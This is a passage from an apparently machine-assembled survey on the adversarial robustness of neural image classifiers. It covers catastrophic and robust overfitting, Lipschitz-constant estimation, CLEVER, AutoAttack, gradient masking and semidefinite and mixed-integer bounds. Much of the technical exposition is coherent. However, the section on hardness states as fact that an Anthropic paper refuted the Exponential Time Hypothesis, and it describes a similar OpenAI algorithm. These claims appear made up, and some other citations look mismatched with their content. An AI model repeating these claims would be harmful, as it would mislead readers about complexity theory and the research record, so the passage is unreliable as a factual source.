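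Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of four did with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Pan compared this with published results from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which tests more than twenty fast methods on identical architectures without extra training data. GradAlign scored 48.0% there and plain FGSM training 37.3%. PGD training with weight averaging also scored 50.5% but took about twice as long as Pan's method.

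Four runs are too few to show that the remedy is reliable. As Pan notes, they are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by an epoch, and final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. Resets do not fix plain FGSM training either, because the running average survives the initial collapse but eventually drifts too.

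### Robust overfitting

PGD training avoids this sudden collapse, but robustness on test images can still decline more slowly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and reduced the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Shortly after the first reduction, the error on test images under ten-step PGD was 43.2%. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. Training for longer seldom does this much harm in ordinary deep learning.

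The slope penalty partly explains this, because it acts only at the training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training continued, the average gradient of the loss shrank on training images but grew on test images. A Lipschitz constraint on the layers bounds the network's sensitivity at every input, including new images, although the margins may still be narrower on those.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists memorization and sharp loss landscapes, where small weight changes raise the loss steeply, as the main suspected causes. Memorization may be especially harmful with standard labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 even when the attacked image is ambiguous. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) therefore regularizes mainly the images hardest to learn. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation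 Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions another approach, self-guided label smoothing, which replaces the standard labels with softer probabilities that the network itself produces.

Early stopping limits robust overfitting by keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Averaging the weights over many updates can improve robust accuracy considerably further. In the benchmark results that Pan reports, every method already uses early stopping, but averaging still raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10, from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 17.0% to 19.8% on Tiny-ImageNet.

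Weight averaging usually runs alongside training without affecting it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, feed the average back into training. After each epoch they replace the weights with

λ · previous weights + (1 − λ) · current weights,

and continue from there. Early in training λ is small, so the network learns quickly. It then grows towards 1, so each epoch changes the network less. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, this reduced both the swings in robust accuracy early in training and the decline later on. They support the method with a proof that the network's predictions change little between epochs when λ is close to 1. The proof explains why the decline slows, but it does not show that the weights training settles on are more robust on new images.

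## Measuring sensitivity by search: gradients, local slopes and attacks

Any steep slope or damaging change that a search finds is real, but the search may miss worse ones. Like empirical robust accuracy, the other search-based measures can therefore make a network look more robust than it is, by underestimating the maximum slope or overestimating the minimum distance to an adversarial example.

### Slopes at the data points

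The simplest measure is the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each image in a set S. Researchers report its average or its maximum:

average norm = (1/|S|) · Σ ‖J(x)‖₂

maximal norm = max over x in S of ‖J(x)‖₂

The largest gradient norm across a set of images is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The average norm describes a typical image and may be far smaller. Neither measures sensitivity at points between the images.

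One backward pass through the network gives one row of the Jacobian, which holds the derivatives of a single score. The full Jacobian takes ten passes for a CIFAR-10 image and 1,000 for an ImageNet image, where it has 150 million entries. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, estimate that measuring all 1.2 million training images takes almost as much compute as a full training run. A simple count of passes suggests it takes even more, because measurement needs 1,000 passes per image and a 90-epoch training run needs only 90.

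Khromov and Singh therefore used a random subset of 200,000 images. To estimate the error this caused, they computed the norm at every training image for a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and then drew random subsets. On average, the maximum over a subset was below the maximum over the whole set by 21% with 50,000 images, 11% with 200,000 and 6% with 400,000. The maximum was still rising at 400,000 images, so the network could well have steeper slopes at new images than at any in the training set.

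Comparing the scores of pairs of images gives a weaker lower bound on the Lipschitz constant than the largest Jacobian norm does. For a small network late in training, the steepest slope between any two training points was 8.8, while the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4. The slope between two distant points averages steep stretches with flatter ones. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of images.

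Another option is to move the input by gradient steps towards steeper slopes. Luo and colleagues used this method to check the Lipschitz constants of common activation functions. They found 1/2 for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and 1/4 for the sigmoid, although earlier papers had given 1 for both. The method needs a function with useful second derivatives. A ReLU network is linear within each cell of its input space, so the slope there is constant and the search has no direction to follow.

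### How close sampled slopes come to the steepest

Khromov and Singh studied networks trained without a Lipschitz constraint. They asked whether the maximal norm or the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is closer to the network's true constant.

The first example was small enough to search densely. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units correctly classified all 45 training points in a plane, 15 from each of three overlapping classes. The maximal norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 in a search over a million points covering the whole square. The product bound was 389.1. The maximum at the training points was thus within 6% of the steepest slope found, while the product bound was 2.7 times that slope.

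The training points did so well because the scores change fastest near the decision boundary, and overlapping classes put some training points close to it. This grid check is impossible for images. In the plane, a million points form a grid with a spacing of 0.01, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour numbers, so even a grid with two values for each would need 2³⁰⁷² points, a number with 925 digits.

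For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the product bound exceeded the maximal norm by about 40 orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh looked for signs that the true Lipschitz constant lies far above the sampled maximum. They averaged pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest norms in a ResNet-18, creating a million "hard" mixtures. The norms at these mixtures were higher than at ordinary training images, but by less than a factor of 2. On a small dataset of one-dimensional signals, adding random noise to the inputs hardly changed the maximal norm.

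They also attacked CIFAR-10 training images with 1,000 steps of PGD in an l2 ball of radius 0.5. The table shows the largest norm before and after the attack for convolutional networks of different widths, measured in channels.

| Width | At the training images | At the attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 140 |
| 7 | 634 | 658 |
| 10 | 756 | 739 |
| 20 | 172 | 173 |
| 30 | 124 | 129 |
| 40 | 106 | 102 |

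The attack changed the maximal norm by at most 6% in either direction, much less than the differences between widths. Slopes are steepest where the number of weights roughly equals the number of training images, which here happens at a width of 11 or 12. At that size a network can only just fit its training data, and wider networks fit it more smoothly. The test loss rises and falls in the same way, a pattern known as double descent. As Khromov and Singh shuffled more of the labels, slopes similarly grew for as long as the network could still memorize them, then shrank.

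These results are good evidence about typical inputs. At training images, mixtures and noisy inputs, the slopes are of the same order as the sampled maximum, and for deep networks the product bound is almost uninformative about them. But the results don't rule out a much steeper slope close to some image, because the mixtures lie only on straight lines between images, and PGD searches for a high loss, which may not occur where the slope is steepest. A certificate requires the maximum slope over the whole ball. In the two-dimensional example, using 135.8 instead of 144.2 would make every certified radius 6% too large, and for images nobody knows the size of the error.

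### The steepest ratio within a ball

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched around each test image instead of measuring only at the image. Their empirical Lipschitz constant is

(1/n) · Σᵢ max over ‖x′ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − x′‖∞,

where the numerator adds up the absolute changes in all the outputs. The search for the maximum works like PGD, but it climbs the ratio instead of the loss. Yang and colleagues took ten steps of size ε/5, so the cost per image is about the same as that of a ten-step attack. The ratio is undefined at xᵢ itself, so the search has to start elsewhere in the ball.

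The ratio compares every point with the centre of the ball, so it can miss steep slopes between two other points. Suppose the output stays constant for the first 90% of the way to the edge and then rises with a slope of 100. The ratio at the edge is only 10, although the local Lipschitz constant is at least 100. But the ratio is more relevant to the robustness of the central image, because an attack has to start from that image. If a search could find the true maximum of the ratio for the lead over each rival class, it could certify the image's robustness. Ten gradient steps give only a lower bound on that maximum.

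When the ratio is averaged over the test set, a few images around which the scores change very steeply can go unnoticed in a moderate average or account for most of a high one. The ratio also depends on the norms. For ten classes and 3,072 inputs, it can be anywhere from 1 to 175 times the value obtained for the same change with l2 norms on both sides. Yang and colleagues reported results from about 1 on MNIST to over 32,000 on a subset of ImageNet, so comparisons make sense only within one dataset and one budget. Like every slope, the ratio also depends on the scale of the scores.

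### CLEVER

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) tries to estimate the slope that sampling missed. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, started from the local form of the margin certificate. Let g(x) be the lead of the predicted class over a rival class j, and let L be the largest gradient norm of g in a ball of radius R around the image x₀. No change smaller than

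min(g(x₀) / L, R)

can make class j win. For an l2 budget the gradient norm is also l2, and for an l-infinity budget it is the sum of absolute values.

To estimate L, CLEVER uses a theorem from extreme-value statistics. As samples grow, the distribution of their largest value can approach only three families of curves (after suitable rescaling), and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end:

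G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a.

The procedure for one image and one rival class is as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in the ball and compute the gradient norm of g at each.
2. Keep the largest norm, and repeat with new points until there are 500 such maxima.
3. Fit the curve G to the 500 maxima and take its upper end a as the estimate of L.
4. Divide g(x₀) by this estimate and cap the result at R.

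If the lead is 2, the largest sampled norm is 8 and the fitted upper end is 10, the CLEVER score is 2/10 = 0.20. Using the sampled maximum instead would give 2/8 = 0.25. Each score requires 512,000 gradients, so covering all nine rival classes for a CIFAR-10 image takes about 4.6 million, compared with 20 for a 20-step attack.

On most networks the scores were plausible. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with randomly chosen target classes, the average l2 score was 0.30, and the strongest attack that Weng and colleagues ran needed an average change of 0.65. But a true lower bound cannot exceed the size of a successful attack, and some scores did. On Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, this happened for up to 25% of images. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score against the runner-up class was 0.60, but the attack needed an average change of only 0.26.

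To support the method, Weng and colleagues ran a statistical test and found that the reverse Weibull curve fitted the sampled maxima for nearly all images. A good fit does not show that the samples include the steepest region. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, about 95% of the volume of an l2 ball lies in the outermost 0.1% of its radius. Weng and colleagues used a radius of 5, so nearly all points drawn uniformly from a ball of that size are more than 4.99 from the image, but attacks on their CIFAR-10 networks succeeded at average distances below 0.3.

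A later version also uses curvature. In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), b is the gradient norm of the lead at the image and a is an estimate of the largest curvature in the ball. After a change of length r, the lead is at least g(x₀) − br − ar²/2, which stays positive up to

r = (−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x₀))) / a.

This version requires smooth activation functions, so it does not apply to ReLU networks. On a small CIFAR-10 network, its average score was slightly higher than the original's for the runner-up class (0.026 versus 0.024) and lower for random targets (0.036 versus 0.049).

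### The smallest change that alters the decision

The quantity that CLEVER tries to bound is the minimal perturbation:

Δ(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ gets a different class from x.

Δ depends only on the network's decisions, so scaling the scores does not change it. It is also more informative than robust accuracy at a single budget, because knowing Δ for every correctly classified test image would give the true robust accuracy at every budget.

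For a linear classifier, Δ is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. The classifier in the earlier example, with weights (2, −1) and a margin of 1.5, has an l-infinity distance of 1.5/3 = 0.5 and an l2 distance of 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.67. For a deep network, the size of the change made by any successful attack is an upper bound on Δ. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small bound by minimizing the size of the change plus a penalty that applies while the original class still has the highest score. Another method is to repeat a fixed-budget attack at several budgets and take the smallest one that succeeds as the bound.

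Such an attack is reliable only for the norm it minimizes. Weng and colleagues ran an l2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack and an iterated form of FGSM, which is an l-infinity attack, on the same MNIST network. The average l2 distance to the adversarial examples was 1.50 for Carlini–Wagner and 4.44 for FGSM, so FGSM alone would have made the network look about three times as robust in that norm. In the l-infinity norm, FGSM found closer adversarial examples, at an average distance of 0.29 against 0.46 for Carlini–Wagner.

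The search also takes a lot of computation. Weng and colleagues ran 1,000 to 2,000 iterations per image and tuned the step size for each network. Published results are usually averages, which can rise because a few images end up very far from the boundary, even if many others remain easy to attack.

### Accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack

Measuring empirical robust accuracy only requires checking whether an attack succeeds on each image at one perturbation budget, but PGD alone is unreliable for this. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as the two main causes. With a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few iterations, so using many steps does not by itself make an attack strong.

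Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points (steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on in a 100-step run). It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After each halving, it continues from the best point so far. This schedule lets APGD explore the ball with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

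The second change is a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR; "logits" is another word for scores). For an image with correct class y,

DLR = −(score of y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would vanish.

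Across 43 models, robust accuracy averaged 54.8% under the best PGD variant with cross-entropy loss. APGD, which adapts the step size, lowered the average to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the DLR loss. Changing the loss therefore had a larger effect than changing the step size.

AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two older attacks. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

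| Attack | Search | Work per image | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Raises the loss | 100 steps | General gradient attack |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Raises one chosen rival above the correct class | 100 steps for each of 9 rivals | Works at any scale of the scores |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen rival | 100 steps for each of 9 rivals | Minimizes distance instead of raising a loss |
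| Square Attack | Tries random changes to square patches | 5,000 evaluations | Needs no gradients |

AutoAttack uses 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 evaluations of the network on an image that withstands all its attacks, but the user has no settings to tune. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

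Testing with a single attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports results for a face-recognition network trained with a method meant to protect private training data. Its clean accuracy was 95.0%. At an l-infinity budget of 0.031, its accuracy was 88.8% under Square Attack, which alone would have suggested high robustness, but 16.9% under FAB, 0.9% under both versions of APGD, and zero under all four attacks together.

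RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also records each model's clean accuracy, architecture and any extra training data. *VanillaBench* (2026) used 186 of its entries: 98 for CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, 20 for CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still treats AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

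Figures from shortened versions are not directly comparable with the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 steps instead of 100 and left out FAB, and these changes raised accuracies by about half a percentage point. Even the full version covers only one norm and one budget at a time. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which describes a framework for automated robustness tests, reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness when leading CIFAR-10 models are tested on several kinds of change.

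### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a state in which a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that nevertheless exist. A single sigmoid is enough to produce it. Let a classifier with one input x compute

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1000x))

and choose class A if p is above 0.5, which means whenever x is positive. The slope of p reaches 250 at x = 0. At x = 0.1, however, p differs from 1 by only about 10⁻⁴⁴. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1 and its slope to exactly 0.

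With a budget of 0.2, an attacker can push x from 0.1 to below zero. But at x = 0.1, FGSM gets a gradient of zero and does not move, and the Jacobian norm is also zero, so both measurements make the model look perfectly robust. Using the score 1000x instead of p fixes this, because the score's slope is 1,000 everywhere.

This also happens in real networks. Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 defence whose scores were so large that nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant changed none of the network's decisions but let PGD find far more adversarial examples.

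Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that CLEVER has the same weakness. His example puts a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network:

h(x) = ceil(cx) / c,

which rounds each input number up to the next of c levels per unit. With c = 255, the function only reduces the input to ordinary 8-bit precision, so the network is about as vulnerable as before. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so all of CLEVER's sampled gradients are zero and the score is as high as the cap allows.

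CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up one part in 10¹² of each step, then for an image of 3,072 numbers, the chance that any of 512,000 samples places any number on a ramp is about 0.16%. The function satisfies the theory's conditions, but CLEVER would almost certainly miss its very large Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow adds that rounding in a computer can have the same effect without any staircase, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

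Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the method is for designers who know how their network works. Such a designer can compute the network's output with the staircase but treat the staircase's slope as 1 in the backward pass, because h(x) is close to x, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation. They tested it on an ImageNet network with two input transformations that hide gradients. The average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with colours reduced to 3 bits, and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither transformation inflated it. Goodfellow's point about silent failures still holds, because a user who does not know where the gradients vanish cannot replace them.

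Masking made many early evaluations of defences misleading. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defence's design. They distinguished three causes: operations with missing or incorrect gradients, such as the staircase; randomness, which makes the gradient from a single run misleading; and vanishing or exploding gradients. They examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference whose developers claimed they were robust against attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks designed for each cause could get around those seven defences.

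Training can also mask gradients unintentionally, as in catastrophic overfitting. Talluri cites work showing that even TRADES can do this with certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and β.

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs, and the sigmoid classifier shows three of them:

- **Random sampling succeeds where a gradient attack fails.** A quarter of the points within 0.2 of x = 0.1 are negative, so random guesses soon find one, while FGSM finds none.
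- **A larger budget does not help the attack.** FGSM stays at x = 0.1 whatever its budget.
- **An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some inputs.** Without a limit it could turn any image into one of another class, so a failure must come from the search.

Passing these checks does not prove that gradients are useful. Random sampling rarely finds adversarial examples for images even when many exist, and Square Attack can miss nearly all of them, as it did on the face-recognition network. Designing a special attack for every suspicious network takes a lot of work, so *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes metrics that treat masking as a matter of degree. Talluri's framework includes an automatic check, and 92% of the configurations it flagged reportedly had masked gradients. That figure does not include masked networks that the check missed.

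### Attacks that go beyond AutoAttack

Gradients can also mislead an attack without vanishing. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied attacks that maximize a loss equal to the highest rival score minus the correct score. Lowering the correct score and raising the rival score can require moving the input in opposite directions. Suppose moving the input right lowers the correct score by 3 per unit and the rival score by 1. The loss rises by 2 per unit, so the attack moves the input right. If the correct score soon stops falling, the attack gets stuck there, even though moving left might have raised the rival score enough to change the decision.

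The margin decomposition attack from Ma and colleagues first follows only one of the two scores in the loss, the correct class's or the rival's, alternating with each restart. It then switches to the full loss. On four CIFAR-10 defences with strongly imbalanced gradients, raising only the rival score worked better than attacking the full loss. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing (training on softened labels) as a major cause of the imbalance.

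On six of the 17 adversarially trained models tested, the new attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 2% compared with the best existing single attack. An ensemble version was stronger than AutoAttack on most of the 17 models, and Talluri's overview gives a count of 16 out of 20. Leaderboard figures based on AutoAttack are therefore still too high for many models. The correction was usually a few points, much less than the drops AutoAttack itself caused for the 13 models whose earlier evaluations had been weakest.

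## Measuring sensitivity by proof: upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant

A certificate requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and a search cannot provide one. Methods for computing upper bounds differ in how close the bounds are to the true constant and how much computation they take.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU network is linear within each cell of its input space, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian in any cell. For a network with one hidden layer and a single output,

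f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ · ReLU(uⱼ · x + bⱼ),

the slope in a cell is the sum of the vectors αⱼuⱼ over the active units. Finding the constant means finding the longest sum that any cell produces. Choosing the units one by one does not work, because adding a vector can lengthen or shorten the sum, depending on which others are already in it. With 100 units and two inputs, there are at most 5,051 cells, which a computer can check in turn. With 100 inputs, there can be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

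Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended the result from the l2 norm to every lp norm. Checking every linear region of such a network takes time roughly proportional to nᵈ for n units and d inputs, and the proof by Froese, Grillo and colleagues is strong evidence that no method can remove d from the exponent.

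The Lipschitz constant is also hard to approximate. Froese and colleagues note that approximating it to within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. For deep networks, the problem can be hard even with only one input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses a tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it n times in a row gives 2ⁿ linear pieces, but the network's depth grows only in proportion to n. For such networks, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21, an error of about 5%, unless P = NP (which would mean that efficient methods exist for a huge class of problems that seem to have none).

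Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that efficient algorithms cannot guarantee even a very rough approximation, with an allowed error factor almost proportional to the size of the network, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted this hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. The NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis, but Froese and colleagues had also used it to argue that checking every cell is close to the fastest exact method, and that argument has lost its support. Certification is still no faster in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that a similar algorithm from OpenAI amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

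### How loose the product bound can be

Multiplying the layers' spectral norms takes little computation, but the result can be far too high. Consider a network that computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

which is zero for every input. Its first layer copies x into the pair (x, x), and its last layer subtracts the second number from the first. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2, although the true constant is 0. The first layer sends every input along the direction (1, 1), while the last layer responds only to the perpendicular direction (1, −1).

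Scaman and Virmaux attribute the bound's looseness to this kind of misalignment. The bound is exact only if each activation layer turns the direction that the previous layer stretches most into the direction that the next layer stretches most. For random directions in very wide layers, even the most favourable pattern of active units gives an alignment of only 1/π, where 1 is perfect. If each layer also stretches one direction far more than all others, every activation layer makes the bound too high by a further factor of about π. A network with five linear layers has four activation layers, so its bound is at least 97 times too high. Directions in trained networks are not random, but the bound can be much looser, as in the ResNet-50 whose product bound exceeded its steepest sampled slope by about 40 orders of magnitude.

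Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip searches each pair of neighbouring layers for the activation slopes that give the largest stretch. In the example, the worst case is one active unit and one inactive unit, which gives a bound of 1. For layers of up to 20 units, SeqLip can try every activation pattern (about one million for 20 units). For wider layers it uses gradient ascent, which came within 1% of the exact maximum wherever Scaman and Virmaux could check. But gradient ascent can stop too early and give too low a value, so SeqLip's result for wide layers is an estimate and cannot support a certificate.

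### Semidefinite bounds

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives a guaranteed bound for the whole network. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, write it out for one hidden layer. Take two inputs that differ by Δx, and suppose that the input to unit j changes by Δvⱼ and its output by Δzⱼ. ReLU never decreases and has a slope of at most 1, so Δzⱼ lies between 0 and Δvⱼ, which means that

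Δzⱼ(Δvⱼ − Δzⱼ) ≥ 0.

LipSDP looks for weights λⱼ ≥ 0 and the smallest number ρ such that

(Δf)² + 2 Σⱼ λⱼ Δzⱼ(Δvⱼ − Δzⱼ) ≤ ρ ‖Δx‖²

for all values of Δx and Δzⱼ, including values that the network cannot produce. For values that it can produce, the sum is never negative, so (Δf)² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The condition contains only squares and products, so it holds exactly when a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalues. Minimizing ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve.

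In the example, Δv₁ = Δv₂ = Δx and Δf = Δz₁ − Δz₂. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the left-hand side simplifies to

(Δx)² − (Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂)²,

which is at most (Δx)². LipSDP's bound is therefore 1, half the product bound. It cannot go lower, because the inequalities allow one unit to pass on the change while the other blocks it. The condition also leaves out the constants bⱼ. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has the same weights and a slope of 1 between 0 and 1, so for that function the bound is exact.

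Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version that replaces the separate weights λⱼ with a full matrix that links different units. However, ul Abdeen and colleagues point to published counterexamples in which that version fails to give a valid bound. Using one weight per unit, as above, avoids this problem.

The matrix in LipSDP has a row for every input and every hidden unit, so it grows with the network's depth. A handwritten-digit network with eight hidden layers of 128 units needs more than 1,800 rows, and the computation grows much faster than the matrix. A newer method, ECLipsE, replaces the large matrix condition with a series of small ones that it works through layer by layer. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), its memory use does not grow with depth. ECLipsE's gain over the product bound can be modest in small networks.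 For a three-layer network of width 100, *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a product bound of 26.78 and an ECLipsE bound of 17.88. Switching to ECLipsE would enlarge that network's certified radii by 50%.

### Exact computation over a region

Jordan and Dimakis compute the exact local constant with a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method, LipMIP, gives each ReLU a variable a that equals 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. Computing the gradient involves multiplying a signal s by a at every unit. If s lies between known limits l and u, linear inequalities can express the product t = s · a:

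l · a ≤ t ≤ u · a

s − u(1 − a) ≤ t ≤ s − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, the first line makes t zero, and when a = 1, the second line makes t equal to s. The solver then searches for the input and the pattern of active units that give the steepest slope.

LipMIP handles l1 and l-infinity norms on a bounded region. It can take exponential time, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis consider it unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers. They use it mainly on smaller networks, to measure how far faster methods are from the exact value.

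Exact methods also need care at the kinks of ReLU. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, but PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and computes a slope of 2 at x = 0, so a computed gradient can exceed every true slope. Jordan and Dimakis proved that this error disappears when the units' kinks intersect only in the ways that generic weights allow, as they do in almost every network. ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is an exception because both kinks lie at zero. On a region that contains zero, LipMIP could treat one unit as active and the other as inactive at that point, and return 1 instead of the correct value, 0.

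### Local bounds from active units

A way to tighten the bound with less computation is to find the units that stay on or stay off throughout the ball around an image. Suppose the input to a first-layer unit is −0.5 and its weight vector has length 2. Within an l2 distance of 0.2, that input can change by at most 0.4, so it stays negative and the unit outputs zero throughout the ball. The local bound can therefore leave out that unit's row of the weight matrix. For units in later layers, similar limits on how far their inputs can move follow from the bounds on the earlier layers.

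If no unit can switch within the ball, the network is linear there, and the product of the remaining matrices is its exact slope. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on the interval from 0.1 to 0.3, both units stay active and their slopes cancel, so the local bound is 0.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adds this information to a layer-by-layer semidefinite bound. LipSDP allows every unit any slope from 0 to 1, but the local version gives each unit its own range, which narrows to a single value when the unit cannot switch. The bounds hold for the whole region and approach the norm of the Jacobian as the region shrinks. Unlike a global bound, they must be recomputed for each image. A larger region also lets more units switch, which reduces the advantage at the large radii that are hardest to certify.

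### Training can tighten the product bound

A network can often compute the same function with many different sets of weights, and the product bound may be loose for some and tight for others. For example, the weights in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) can all shrink to zero without changing the output, which lowers the product bound from 2 to 0. Penalizing the bound during training encourages such changes.

Kuang and colleagues prove this for a chain of square matrices whose product is the identity. The true constant is 1, and the minimum of the product bound is also 1. At that minimum, each matrix stretches all directions equally. The theorem covers only networks without activation functions, but Kuang and colleagues cite Leino and colleagues, who had observed that the product bound of their GloRo networks became tight during training.

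Kuang and colleagues replace ReLU with the pair (cos v, sin v) for each input v, to make a tight bound easier to achieve. The slopes of the pair are −sin v and cos v, and their squares add up to 1. The pair therefore preserves the length of every small change in v, while an inactive ReLU removes the change. Training adds μ times the product bound to the loss. At intervals, it multiplies μ by the current bound divided by the target, so the penalty becomes stronger when the bound is above the target and weaker when it is below.

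The November 2026 version of the paper compares this method with four specialised layers (AOL, CPL, SLL and Sandwich) on MNIST, at ten target bounds between 10 and 100. Sandwich's weight formula guarantees that LipSDP's condition holds. The table gives the training cross-entropy at three of the target bounds.

| Method | Bound 10 | Bound 27.8 | Bound 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 0.0166 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
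| CPL | 0.00031 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SLL | 0.00040 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sandwich | 0.00044 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| ReLU with penalty | 0.00330 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Cosine and sine with penalty | 0.00055 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The new method had the lowest loss at seven of the ten targets, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest. At the three loosest targets, ReLU networks with the penalty also beat all four specialised layers, so much of the gain there comes from the penalty. The choice of activation mattered more at tight bounds.

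These are training losses, which are a poor guide to certified accuracy. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every target. When the loss is this small, dividing it by 2.5 corresponds to widening the margin by about ln 2.5, or 0.92. At a bound of 100, that adds only 0.92 / 141 = 0.0065 to the certified radius, which is the new method's whole gain over Sandwich. At a bound of 10, CPL's loss is 1.8 times lower than the new method's, which by the same calculation adds about 0.04 to CPL's radius. The comparison shows that a product bound need not prevent a network from fitting its data, but it does not show that the new method gives larger certificates.

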